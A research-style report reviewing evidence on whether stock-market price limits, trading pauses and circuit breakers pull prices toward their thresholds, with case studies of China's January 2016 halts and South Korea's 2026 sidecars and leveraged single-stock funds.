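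Studies that report rising and falling prices separately usually find a stronger effect for rising prices. This was the case in Taiwan and Malaysia, and *The magnet effect of price limits* (Boonyasitphawee, 2020) found a strong effect at Thailand's upper limit and an inconsistent one at the lower limit. In Korea, volume rose more before upper-limit hits, but returns accelerated more sharply before lower-limit hits.

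A stronger effect at upper limits fits the fear of being locked out better than it fits the borrowing model of Chen and colleagues, but it could have other causes. Short selling was difficult in Korea and Malaysia, so fewer people could add to a fall in price. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes how some speculators in China deliberately push a share to its upper limit and sell it the next day. Their buying would make prices speed up near the limit even if they had no fear of being locked out.

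### Thresholds that pause trading

On the Spanish stock exchange, a share that reached its limit switched to a five-minute auction and then resumed normal trading. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no magnet effect there. Even prices very close to the limit went on to hit it less often than expected. On days without a hit, prices near the limit turned back, as they must if they don't hit it. Days with a hit give stronger evidence, because prices slowed down before reaching the limit even though selecting those days should make prices look as if they sped up.

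Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, reached the same conclusion from 3,271 short interruptions on two large European exchanges. The market had many high-frequency traders, who trade by computer within fractions of a second. Trading activity and volatility fell as prices neared the threshold, and prices even began to recover before downward interruptions.

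The results were the same whether the exchange published its thresholds or kept them secret, which fits neither explanation well. Traders rushing to beat a known threshold should have made prices accelerate more where the thresholds were published, while traders calming down because they knew a pause was coming should have made prices slow more there. The slowdown may be what happens after a sudden price move, once other traders see a bargain. Traders may also have learned roughly where the secret thresholds lay.

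Evidence from the US is split. According to *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020), Brogaard and Roshak (2016) compared extreme price moves in the 2,000 largest US stocks before and after single-stock safeguards were introduced in 2010, using stocks not yet under the rule as a control group. Well-informed traders seemed to hold back near the threshold to avoid tripping it. The same survey lists a 2019 study by Hautsch and Horvath that found a magnet effect on Nasdaq in data from 2010 to 2014.

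### The halts of March 2020

Whole-market halts are so rare that most of the recent evidence comes from March 2020. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, reports on a study of that month's four US halts based on high-frequency trading records. After trading resumed, selling pressure eased and returns became more stable. The fuller announcement in the Jamaica Observer, *The World Federation of Exchanges finds circuit breakers effective*, adds that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The researchers took this as evidence against a magnet effect.

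The Federation is the trade association of the exchanges that run these safeguards, and its chief executive used the results to argue that the US rules are well designed. The data are still useful, but this is a reason to treat them with care. The study's design is a bigger limitation. It compared the smallest companies in the S&P 500 with those just outside the index and found no difference, but a market-wide halt stops trading in both groups, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without a halt. Also, the halt on 9 March came within five minutes of the open, so traders had little time to rush to trade before it.

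Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine market halts in six countries that month and reached a different conclusion. Prices accelerated substantially before the halts, and traders began to behave more alike. However, the researchers used the same kind of curve as the Korean study and measured time backward from the halt, so the method itself would produce some apparent acceleration. Trading volume fell before most of the halts.

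In Subrahmanyam's model, sellers bring their trades forward, which should raise volume, so the fall in volume is unexpected. If buyers withdraw instead, a few sales can push the price down quickly. That would reconcile the two studies, as prices could fall faster while traders held back. However, Chen and colleagues found that volume in US index futures rose near the thresholds, which doesn't fit this explanation.

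### Why the studies disagree

Sifat and Mohamad list 33 studies published up to about 2020, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. Sorting their list by market and by data gives these counts:

| Studies | Found a magnet effect | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 12 |
| Shares and share indexes | 19 | 9 |
| Futures | 2 | 3 |
| China only | 4 | 5 |
| Daily data | 7 | 5 |
| Data from within the day | 14 | 7 |

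This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight. Sifat and Mohamad conclude that the question is far from settled, mainly because most of the studies can't reliably show what prices would have done without the limit. The Chinese studies show how much the findings depend on method. Two of them used intraday data on Chinese shares from 2000 to 2011. One used a linear regression and found a magnet effect, and the other used a logit model, which estimates the probability of an event, and found none.

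The answer can depend on how "near" is defined. *Empirical Validation of a Dual-Defense Mechanism Reshaping Wholesale Electricity Price Dynamics (2026)* examines Singapore's electricity market, where high prices can trigger a temporary cap. Generators have a reason to keep prices just below the trigger, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. Some sign of avoidance appeared under one definition of closeness but disappeared when the band was set at 5% or 15%, and the paper concludes that there was no consistent evidence of it.

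Whether prices speed up near a limit can also depend on the market and on which limit they are approaching. Being locked out of a futures contract matters less to a trader who can sell something very similar elsewhere. Du and colleagues mention a study that found no magnet effect in Nikkei futures and attributed this to their trading in both Osaka and Singapore. In Brazilian index futures, Fernandes and Rocha (2006) found that prices calmed near the lower limit while volatility rose near the upper one.

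The mix of investors probably explains some of the variation in results. In Taiwan, the effect seems to come from individuals without special information, and it weakens in trading that institutions dominate. But individuals also do much of the trading in China, where results are divided, so the mix of investors can't be the whole explanation.

A narrow limit should pull prices more strongly than a wide one because it is easier to reach, and the Korean comparison supports this. But width can't explain why the Spanish and Korean results point in opposite directions. The two markets differ far more in what happens after a hit. In Korea, about two-thirds of the shares that hit the upper limit were still there at the close, and 78% of those opened higher the next day. A buyer who waited would usually have had to pay more, so hurrying made sense. In Spain, a buyer would have waited five minutes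 for an auction in which she could buy at the same price as everyone else.

### What the evidence supports

For rules that cap prices for the rest of the day, the evidence favours a real but moderate magnet effect, mostly toward upper limits. The best support comes from the Korean study, which compared how prices accelerated toward the same rise with and without a limit at that level. It suggests that the rule caused about half of the acceleration that a simple retrospective analysis would show. The studies of Taiwan are consistent with this. Findings from China are contradictory and most other markets lack a clean control, so it is unsafe to assume an effect of that size elsewhere.

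For pauses of a few minutes in a single share, the evidence leans against a magnet effect, at least when an auction follows. The European studies found that prices slowed near the limit, even though the method would tend to make them look faster. The comparison of US stocks before and after 2010 also found traders holding back. The Nasdaq result contradicts these findings, so the question is not settled.

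It remains uncertain whether prices speed up as they near a whole-market halt. The March 2020 studies cover a handful of days in one crisis and disagree about those days. Evidence from China's four-day experiment with circuit breakers in January 2016 is also mixed. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues found that the chance of a further fall and ordinary volatility did not change as the index neared the trigger, but sudden price jumps became more likely. Jumps did not become more likely in a comparison period without the rule.

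## How do traders change their orders near a threshold?

A price can fall toward the level that triggers a trading halt because sellers are rushing to sell, because buyers have cancelled their orders, or because someone is trying to trigger the halt. These causes look alike on a price chart, which is one reason the studies of price acceleration disagree. Records of individual orders can distinguish some of these causes.

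A market order trades immediately at the best available price. A standing order is a bid or offer that waits in the order book.

### What each behaviour looks like in the order book

Traders who bring sales forward send more and larger market orders as the threshold gets close. If buyers cancel their standing orders, fewer sales can push the price just as far. In the order book from the start of this report, someone has to sell 1,000 shares to bring the best bid down from $25.00 to $24.20. If buyers first cancel half of the bids above $24.20, 500 shares are enough.

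Under price limits, trading continues at the limit itself, so a trader's place in the queue matters. When a share is stuck at an upper limit of $110, more people want to buy at that price than to sell, and exchanges usually fill the earliest orders at a given price first. A buyer can't join that queue early, because an order to buy at $110 trades immediately while anyone is still selling for less. She can instead buy just below $110, before the sellers disappear. Or she can order more shares at $110 than are left on offer, which pushes the price to the limit and puts the unfilled part of her order at the head of the queue.

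A trader who deliberately pushes the price to the threshold keeps buying when waiting would be cheaper, then sells soon afterwards. An order book doesn't identify traders, so researchers need account records to show that the same people did both.

### New York, October 1997

Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000), in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, reconstructed the order books of 100 New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) stocks around the first market-wide halt, on 27 October 1997. The Dow came within six points of the trigger at 1:59 p.m., recovered a little, and fell through it at 2:36. This let them compare a half-hour far from the trigger with one that ended in a near-miss and one that ended in the halt.

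Sellers sent more market orders in the last nine minutes of both close approaches to the trigger. But a similar burst had come at about 1:20, when the trigger was still far away, and the average sell order was larger in that earlier half hour, so the selling may have been what any falling market produces. Buyers made unusually large cancellations of standing orders in the last nine minutes of both approaches, but nothing similar happened in the half hour far from the trigger. Two approaches on one afternoon are limited evidence, but they point to buyers withdrawing more than to sellers hurrying. The SEC's analysis of the two days found no single cause for the fall, but named worry about an early close as one thing that may have sped it up.

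Jian and colleagues found the reverse pattern in China's index futures before the halts of January 2016. Demand for immediate trading rose significantly, while the supply of standing orders did not change much.

The NYSE still accepted new orders and cancellations during the 1997 halt, but traders sent few of either. The number of stocks in the sample with no standing buy orders rose from 4 to 15. Goldstein and Kavajecz couldn't tell whether traders chose to stay away or didn't know they could still send orders.

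The order book thinned most the next day, when traders were slow to replace expired orders. The average gap between the best standing buy and sell orders widened from $0.75 on Monday to $2.90 on Tuesday. But the gap between the exchange's quoted prices stayed at about $0.25, because people on the trading floor offered prices in between. These were specialists, dealers whom the exchange required to keep a market going in their assigned stocks, and floor brokers, who traded for clients.

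Large investors may have stopped displaying their orders and handed them to floor brokers, who could respond to events minute by minute, or the specialists may have risked more of their own money. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, or show whether traders left because of the crash or because they feared another halt. The thin order book also left few sell orders in the way of a rising price, which helps to explain why the Dow regained 337 points that day.

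### Buying to reach the limit in Shenzhen

Suppose a Chinese share closes at 100 yuan, and then good news adds 8 yuan to its value. The daily limit is 110. If speculators buy until the share closes at 110, other investors conclude that it would have gone higher without the limit. They pay 112 or 113 the next morning, the speculators sell to them, and the price later drifts back to 108. The speculators don't have to agree on a plan, because they can all see from the rising price that the limit is within reach.

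In *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017) looked for this pattern in account records from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange for 2012 to 2015. They sorted individual investors into five groups by the size of their shareholdings in the previous year and put institutions in a sixth. The top group of individuals held more than 10 million yuan on average.

When a share closed at the 10% upper limit, large investors bought a net 0.69% of the company's tradable shares that day and sold 0.51% the next day. On an average day, their trading amounts to only 0.44%. About 84% of the large accounts bought on the first day and sold on the second. Investors with less than 5 million yuan sold on the day of the limit hit and bought the day after.

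The profit came overnight. Measured against similar companies, shares that closed at the limit opened 2.44% higher the next morning, while shares that rose between 9% and 10% without closing at the limit opened 0.51% lower. So a small difference in the closing price changed the next morning's price by about three percentage points. Shares that had hit the limit peaked on the second day at 2.59% above their limit price, but after 120 trading days they were 1.21% below it.

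The reversal was larger when the large investors had bought more. On ordinary days, their buying came before further gains, so they were generally good at choosing shares. Their buying predicted losses only around limit hits and, more weakly, after other very large rises.

Momentum could still explain this. If small investors chase any share that has jumped 10%, large investors can buy first and sell to them, whether or not there is a limit. To test this, Chen, Gao and colleagues used 119 companies that the exchange had labelled for "special treatment", usually after two years of losses. The label narrows the daily limit from 10% to 5%. Investors know by the end of January that the label is coming, but the exchange applies it in March or April, so when the limit tightens, investors learn almost nothing new about the company.

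| | Before the label (10% limit), days with a rise above 5% | After the label (5% limit), days at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large investors, same day | Bought 0.11% of shares | Bought 0.15% |
| Large investors, next day | Bought slightly more | Sold 0.05% |

The overnight gain was 1.6 percentage points larger under the tighter limit, and the price fell much further over the following months. Rises of more than 4% in a day also became more common, although a tighter limit is supposed to restrain them. The comparison isn't exact, because a rise above 5% under the old rule might have been 9%. But the switch from buying to selling on the second day is hard to explain without the limit.

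The records give each group's daily total, not the timing or purpose of its orders, and Chen, Gao and colleagues did not try to identify manipulators. An investor who joined the queue at 110 yuan and sold the next morning would look the same in the records as one who pushed the price there. Either way, the profit depends on the limit, which makes this the clearest documented case of traders using a safeguard to make a profit. The 2.44% is also a rough estimate of what a place near the front of the queue is worth. A place at the back is worth less because those orders fill only if many holders sell, which is when the price is most likely to drop.

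Large investors sold on the day a stock hit its lower limit and sold more the next day, so their trading did not mirror the strategy used at the upper limit. Profiting from a fall would have required short selling, which was difficult and expensive in China.

The strategy also needs buyers the next morning. In *Daily Momentum and New Investors in Emerging Stock Markets*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that Chinese share prices tend to keep moving in the same direction from one day to the next, and traced this to new investors. The same pattern appears in several other emerging markets but is rare in developed ones, so pushing shares to a limit would probably be less profitable there.

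### Fast traders who buy into the fall

*FCA: Analysis Of Circuit Breakers in the UK* (Markets Media, 2017) describes research by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK market regulator, that suggests the opposite. On the London Stock Exchange, a large enough price move triggers a five-minute auction. For the 100 largest companies, the trigger was a move of more than 3% from the last trade or 8% from the last auction. The FCA studied 51 such halts between January 2014 and June 2015, all in large or medium-sized companies and all after a fall in price.

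High-frequency trading firms bought while prices were falling and kept buying after trading resumed. Large investment banks did most of the selling. Some of the firms' buying closed out earlier short positions, which they had balanced with shares bought in dark pools, private venues that don't display orders. Counting all venues, the firms were still net buyers during the falls. The banks also saved large orders for the reopening auction, so some traders delayed trades near a halt instead of bringing them forward.

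The FCA excluded halts that followed company news or came near the start or end of the day. The remaining price falls were the kind most likely to reverse, and buying during such a fall is profitable for a fast trader. The result therefore doesn't show what these firms would do in a crash with a real cause. The banks may have been passing on orders from clients, including other high-frequency firms.

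### What happens when trading reopens

The most detailed evidence on pauses in US shares comes from *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017), an earlier draft of the study that found a magnet effect on Nasdaq. The draft compares 195 pauses between June 2010 and June 2014 with 1,755 sharp price moves in the same stocks before the rule existed.

Volatility was higher than in the comparison moves for about half an hour before a pause, and trading volume also rose, which is consistent with traders bringing orders forward. But the number of shares available at the best prices was also about 25% higher, so standing orders did not disappear. Hautsch and Horvath argue that a possible pause protects people who trade against the move, because trading will stop if the price keeps moving the same way. Part of the increase may instead come from orders bunching at the best prices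 because the gap between bids and offers had widened.

Until 2013 a US stock had to move 10% within five minutes to trigger a pause, but the comparison moves only had to exceed 5%. So some of the extra volatility may come from larger moves rather than from the rule.

During a pause, traders can enter and cancel orders but nothing trades. They cancel about 70% of the orders they place in those five minutes, compared with more than 80% on normal days, and over half of the orders are still there when trading restarts. A trader who cancels an order and places a new one loses their place in the queue. In the 158 cases where the share price settled within an hour, the price that would have balanced the buy and sell orders was close to the settled price within about a minute. Hautsch and Horvath suggest that pauses could therefore be shorter.

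After trading reopened, volatility was about twice as high as in the comparison moves for half an hour, and the gap between bids and offers was about 20% wider for an hour. In London, the FCA found that trading conditions returned to normal quickly. It compared the hours before and after each halt, but had no set of similar falls without a halt, so the two findings measure different things.

### Repeated pauses on 24 August 2015

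Pauses can also lead to further pauses. On 24 August 2015, US index futures fell 5% before the market opened. A research note by SEC staff, summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, describes a surge of sell orders at a time when far fewer buy and sell orders than usual were waiting to be filled. In the first minutes, the number of shares on offer near the best prices was more than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below normal for exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that people trade like shares.

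*SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (InvestmentNews, 2016) reports 1,278 pauses under Limit Up-Limit Down on August 24, 2015. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, while 80% of such products had none. *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that 60% of the pauses came while prices were recovering from their lows.

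The reopening rules help explain this. After a pause, the exchange where many of the funds were listed held an auction but limited how far the new price could move from the last one. Suppose a fund worth $50 has dropped to $40 and paused, and both the auction and the price band allow a move of 5%. The fund reopens at $42, climbs to the top of its band at $44.10 and pauses again. It reopens at about $46.30, climbs to about $48.60 and pauses a third time before it can return to $50. Two of the three pauses happen while the price is recovering, even though nobody panicked after the first few minutes.

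The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents US funds, argued that the pauses had worked but that reopening caused problems because each exchange had its own rules. The ICI had an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than the funds, but the share of pauses that occurred during the recovery supports its argument.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip, even though the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8%. Many stocks had not yet opened on the NYSE, and the official index used Friday's closing prices for them, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%, short of the 7% trigger.

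### Strategy or mechanics?

Some orders cluster near a threshold for reasons unrelated to it. People tend to set stop-loss orders at round numbers, so if thousands of investors have chosen $20, a price that touches $20 triggers all of those sales together. On a chart this looks like a rush to sell before a halt, though the investors may have placed the orders months earlier. One financial adviser told InvestmentNews that stop-loss orders meant to limit clients' losses to 15% on 24 August 2015 sold at losses of about 30%, because so few buyers were left. The NYSE later stopped accepting such orders. Leveraged funds in South Korea also cluster their orders mechanically, because they must trade in the direction the market has already moved. Stop-loss cascades occur among simulated trading agents too.

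Moving the threshold can help separate orders placed in response to a limit from orders placed at round numbers by habit. Orders that respond to a limit should move when the limit does, as the large investors' trades did in Shenzhen, while stop-loss orders at $20 would stay there. Market-wide triggers also help because they change with each day's close and rarely land on round numbers, so a cluster of sell orders exactly at such a trigger would be hard to explain by habit. Sifat and Mohamad note that data on what investors intend near a threshold are scarce, so researchers usually have to infer motives from the trades.

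Many pauses may involve no strategic trading. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*, studied a change in how the rule sets the day's first reference price for a security that has not traded in an opening auction. After the change, the number of pauses fell by more than 75%, with the largest drop among Tier 2 securities.

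## What happened when trading brakes tripped repeatedly in China and South Korea?

In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker. It tripped four times in four trading days, and regulators suspended it. South Korea's sidecar, which stops only program trading, tripped more often in 2026 than in the previous 24 years combined, but the exchange has kept it.

### China, January 2016

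The CSI 300, an index of large mainland Chinese companies, fell 45% between June and August 2015. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) responded with a circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 from the previous close, up or down, would stop all trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day.

The first trading day under the rule was 4 January. Jian and colleagues give the times at which the index reached each trigger:

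| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Market opens | 9:30 a.m. | 9:30 a.m. |
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | About 1:27 p.m. | About 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

Based on those times, people could trade for about 13 minutes on 7 January. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) puts the closure slightly later, at 10:03, and calls that day's trading session the shortest in the Chinese stock market's 25-year history.

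After the first closure, regulators argued that the rule protected investors, needed some fine-tuning, and would work better once traders adapted. By the end of 7 January the market had lost more than 10% in four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule from the next morning.

### Did the rule cause the falls?

Many commentators blamed the magnet effect. Jian and colleagues looked for it in minute-by-minute index futures data. They found 10 sudden price jumps in 624 minutes of trading under the rule, against 13 in 2,700 minutes over the last ten trading days of December. Jumps were about 3.3 times as frequent under the rule and, on average, more than twice as large. Much of the difference could reflect a crash following a quiet fortnight. The better evidence is their finding, mentioned earlier, that jumps became more likely near the trigger only while the rule was in force. The comparison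 period without the rule also included a move big enough to have tripped it.

However, Jian and colleagues excluded everything after the first halt on each day, so their results don't cover the fall from 5% to 7% that made people suspect the rule.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied 4 and 7 January in two kinds of mainland share: A-shares, which trade in yuan, and B-shares, which trade in foreign currency. They found that the halts delayed prices from adjusting to news and contributed to volatility and speculative trading, and that these effects spilled over between the two markets. They also linked the magnet effect to some traders knowing more than others and to a shortage of buyers near the triggers. Prices were already falling on both days before the first halt, so it is hard to know how much of the later volatility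 the halts caused.

Bad news is one alternative explanation. Jian and colleagues write that no major economic news came out in those four days, but this seems overstated. A survey published on 4 January showed Chinese manufacturing shrinking faster than economists expected, and on the morning of 7 January the central bank lowered the yuan's daily reference rate by about 0.5%, its largest cut since August.

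Investors also had a reason to fear a wave of selling that week. In July 2015 the CSRC had barred shareholders with stakes of more than 5% from selling on the market for six months, and the ban was due to end on 8 January. Anyone who expected those shareholders to sell would want to sell before them, with or without a circuit breaker. On 7 January the CSRC announced new limits on their sales to replace the ban.

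Events after the suspension support both explanations. The Shanghai Composite, another main index, fell more than 5% on 11 January and more than 6% on 26 January, when no circuit breaker was in force, so investors didn't need the rule as a reason to sell. But those falls built up over hours, while the falls on 4 and 7 January went from the first trigger to the second in minutes.

### Two triggers, two points apart

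A third explanation is that the triggers were too close together. As a rough check, Jian and colleagues' figures give a standard deviation of about 0.18% a minute for index futures returns before the first halts. If each minute's move is independent of the last, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. Trading resumed on 4 January with 93 minutes of the session left, so the standard deviation over that period would be 0.18% × √93, or about 1.75%.

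If a price moves randomly, the chance that it touches a given level before the close is twice the chance that it ends the day beyond that level. On this basis, the chance of falling the last two points to the second trigger on 4 January was about 25%, even if nobody changed their behaviour because of the trigger. On 7 January, with 213 minutes left, it was about 45%. If the second trigger had been six points below the first, as in the US, the chances would have been less than 0.1% on 4 January and about 2% on 7 January.

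So at that week's volatility, an ordinary day's movement could easily have closed the market, and sellers could see this. In the earlier example of the woman with two lots of shares, selling everything at once becomes the better choice when the chance of a halt passes 22%. On both days, the chance was above that before anyone rushed to sell.

Random movement doesn't explain the speed, though. A two-point fall in six minutes is more than four standard deviations, and the same fall in one minute is about eleven. Real prices make extreme moves more often than this simple calculation assumes, but not that much more often. Either investors rushed to sell before the second trigger, or sell orders built up during the halt and arrived together when it ended. Either would be an effect of the rule. Most likely, news and the expiring ban made the market fall, and the two-point gap between the triggers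 made it fall much faster after the first halt.

### South Korea's record year

South Korea's benchmark index, the Kospi, rose to about 9,000 within a year of President Lee Jae Myung taking office in June 2025, largely because of a boom in semiconductor shares. By the end of July 2026 it was back below 6,000.

Sidecars tripped repeatedly in both rising and falling markets. Im counts 49 on the Kospi and 32 on the smaller Kosdaq by 23 September 2026, compared with 26 and 19 in 2008, during the global financial crisis. The Kospi total reached 62 by 25 November, compared with 60 in the previous 24 years, according to 이데일리's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026). Sell sidecars tripped on both markets again on 4 December, according to 이데일리's *코스피·코스닥 동반 매도 사이드카…5~6%대 급락 중* (2026).

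The sidecar rules have not changed since 2001, and the Kospi had only three activations in 2025. A modest rise in volatility can explain a twentyfold increase in activations without any rule change, because the chance of reaching a fixed threshold grows very quickly with volatility. Suppose futures start each day at the previous close and move randomly. With a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, they would touch 5% up or down about once every 580 trading days. With 4%, they would do so on about two days in five. In July 2026, sidecars tripped on 14 of the first 20 trading days.

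### The market-wide halts

South Korea also has a circuit breaker, introduced in December 1998. If an index stays at least 8% below its previous close for a minute, trading in that market stops for 20 minutes before the reopening auction. Further triggers come at 15% and 20%, and the 20% trigger ends the day's trading.

On 28 July 2026, investors sold semiconductor shares because they doubted that technology companies' spending on artificial intelligence would pay off. A sell sidecar tripped early in the day, but prices kept falling, and at about 10:14 a.m. the circuit breaker stopped trading on the Kospi. The index fell further after trading resumed and closed down 10.84%, its fourth-largest percentage fall ever. Trading on the Kosdaq also halted that day.

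The next day the Kosdaq halted at 12:19 p.m. and the Kospi at 12:32, when the Kospi was down 8.015%, according to NewsTomato's *코스피·코스닥, 또 동반 서킷브레이커…이틀째 거래 중단* (2026). This time the Kospi recovered some of the loss and closed down 5.98%. It was the first time both markets had halted on consecutive days.

News reports disagree about whether the Kospi's halt on 29 July was its eighth or ninth of the year. It was the ninth, as Korea Exchange figures in 문's *4% 떨어진 건 일도 아냐” 밥 먹듯 사이드카* (2026) show, and the fifteenth since 1998. The Kosdaq had had four halts in 2026, which makes thirteen for the two markets together. The lower number comes from a report by the news agency Yonhap in The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Yonhap called both the 13 July and 28 July halts the seventh, and its English count has been one short since.

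NewsTomato's *코스피·코스닥, 미 기술주 한파에 급락…동반 서킷브레이커* (2026) reported that the tenth Kospi halt came on 15 October, about 15 minutes after the Kosdaq's. The Kosdaq had also halted first on 29 July. Sellers who couldn't trade on the Kosdaq may have sold Kospi shares instead, but bad news from the US was also pushing both markets down.

The eleventh halt, on 6 November, began three minutes after the market opened. The US Nasdaq index had fallen 5.52% overnight, after midterm elections that made investors expect tighter regulation of data centres. The Kospi sidecar is a milder safeguard that is supposed to act before a halt. 윤 (2026), in *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴*, reports that it tripped only at about 9:34, half an hour after the halt began and after trading had resumed.

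South Korea has had a second share-trading venue, Nextrade, since March 2025. When the Korea Exchange triggers a circuit breaker or sidecar, Nextrade applies it at the same time, so sellers couldn't avoid a halt by sending their orders there.

### Funds that have to sell when prices fall

Many people blamed the turmoil on a new kind of fund. On 27 May 2026, South Korea allowed exchange-traded funds that aim to deliver twice the daily return of a single stock, either Samsung Electronics or SK hynix. Officials hoped to attract retail investors who were buying similar products in Hong Kong. The bank Citi estimated that Korean retail investors lost about $38.7 billion on the funds in a month (Lee, 2026, *Leveraged ETF fiasco weighs on Lee administration's economic team*).

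To double a share's return, a fund has to hold twice as much stock as its investors' money would buy. When the price changes, the ratio changes, and the fund has to trade to restore it. Here is a fund with 100 billion won from investors on a day when the share falls 10%:

| Billions of won | Before the fall | After the fall | After the fund sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held | 200 | 180 | 160 |
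| Debt | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Investors' money | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Shares divided by investors' money | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

The fund has to sell 20 billion won of shares because the price fell. If the price had risen 10%, the fund would have held 220 billion won of shares against 120 billion of investors' money and would have had to buy another 20 billion. Many funds use contracts with banks instead of borrowing, but the banks hold shares to cover those contracts and have to trade in the same way.

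These sales lower the price again, which forces more sales. Suppose that selling 20 billion won of shares lowers the price by 1%. The fund sells 2 billion won for each 1% fall, so every 1% fall causes another 0.1%. A fall that would have been 10% becomes 11.1%. If buyers are scarcer and the same sales move the price twice as far, the 10% fall becomes 12.5%. Bloomberg analyst Eric Balchunas pointed out that the underlying shares are less liquid in South Korea than in larger markets, which makes the effect worse.

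The mechanism is real, but it doesn't fit the timing of the halts well. Because the funds promise twice the daily return, they usually rebalance near the close, at 3:30 p.m. in Seoul. The last three halts described above came at about 9:03 a.m., 12:32 p.m. and 12:38 p.m., and the one on 28 July came mid-morning. The funds could have contributed to those falls only if they traded earlier than usual or other traders sold early, expecting the funds to sell later.

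Balchunas also doubted that the funds were the root cause. He saw them as one way for investors to act on worldwide demand for memory-chip shares. Kim Yong-beom, the presidential chief of staff for policy, said that the funds weren't solely responsible and that very active trading by retail investors had amplified the swings, though he had an interest in that conclusion because he was an early supporter of the funds.

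### Do traders rush to beat the sidecar?

Critics of the sidecar make a version of the magnet argument. They say that as futures near the 5% threshold, investors may hurry to place orders before program trading is suspended, which speeds up the move. They also think that orders build up during the five-minute suspension and arrive all at once afterwards. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports both claims but gives no data for either.

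There is reason to doubt the first claim, because the five-minute suspension covers only program orders in the direction of the move, while ordinary orders and futures trading continue. Investors who fear being locked out therefore have much less to lose than Chinese investors did in 2016. The European studies of short pauses also found no rush to trade beforehand. The second claim is more plausible, since the suspended orders come from programs that can all resume at the same moment.

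The Korea Exchange has the records to test this. Its rules allow only one sidecar a day in each market and none in the last 40 minutes of trading, so traders have no suspension to get ahead of when futures approach a 5% move late in the day or for a second time. If the sidecar makes traders rush, futures should accelerate toward 5% when it can still trigger, but not when it can't. Counting activations can't settle the question, because a volatile market would trigger the sidecar often whether or not anyone rushed.

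The exchange defends the sidecar as a safety device that keeps shocks in futures from spreading to shares, according to *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산* (박, 2026). By that standard, it can work even if the market keeps falling. But the sell sidecars of 28 and 29 July didn't prevent market-wide halts on the same days, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the sidecars. Im reports a different criticism, that the trigger can't distinguish a real disruption from a brief gap between futures and share prices or from one large program trade.

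Shin Se-don, an emeritus economics professor at Sookmyung Women's University, thinks the debate is about the wrong thing. He told Lee that the market had overheated and some correction was inevitable, and he pointed out that nobody had complained while prices were rising abnormally. The sidecar record partly supports him. Of the 43 Kospi sidecars up to 29 July, 20 were buy sidecars, which trip when futures rise, so the safeguard was tripping almost as often in rising markets as in falling ones.

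### Proposals for reform

Some Korean experts want to redesign or abolish the sidecar. The US introduced sidecars in 1988 and dropped them in 1999, after the SEC found that halts could interfere with how prices adjust to news. Hong Kong uses temporary price bands instead. The Korea Exchange said in July that it had no plans to abolish the sidecar for now but would improve it if necessary.

The government focused on the leveraged funds. A higher minimum deposit for investors was due to take effect on 31 July. At an emergency meeting on 29 July, officials also considered barring investors from putting more than 20% of their portfolios into these funds. They said they would seek legal powers to lower the funds' leverage from 2 to 1.5 or 1 when markets are unstable, as Hong Kong can.

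Lower leverage would greatly reduce forced selling. After a 10% fall, a fund with a leverage of 2 has to sell 20 billion won of shares for every 100 billion it started with, while a fund with a leverage of 1.5 sells 7.5 billion and a fund with a leverage of 1 sells nothing. But if regulators lowered the ratio from 2 to 1.5 just after the fall in the table, the fund would have to cut its holding from 180 billion won to 120 billion, selling 60 billion instead of 20 billion on the day when buyers were hardest to find.

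### Why one rule lasted and the other did not

South Korea's circuit breaker tripped on far more days in 2026 than China's ever did, yet it didn't set off the same race to the next trigger. Its second trigger is seven points below the first. On 28 July the index fell more than 11% from its previous close, still about four points short of the second trigger. With China's two-point gap, a 10% fall would have closed the market for the day, and traders would have known that when trading resumed after the halt at 8%.

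The Korean halts were also less threatening because traders knew from experience that the market would reopen after 20 minutes. In China, the first halt on 4 January had led to a closure within minutes, so investors had good reason to expect the same three days later, which may be why the second episode was so much faster. Regulators had argued that traders would adapt with time, but this was never tested because traders first adapted by selling sooner.

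## Where does trading go when one market pauses?

South Korea's second share-trading venue stops whenever the main exchange does, so sellers cannot avoid a halt by sending their orders elsewhere. In Frankfurt or London, a shareholder can often keep selling on a rival venue while the main market pauses. Halts could make prices less stable if they only push sellers into thinner markets.

### Moving before the halt

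Subrahmanyam also modelled two markets for the same asset, a "dominant" one with more liquidity and a smaller satellite. In the model, some traders switch to the satellite when a halt looks likely. Volatility and liquidity then fall on the dominant market and rise on the satellite.

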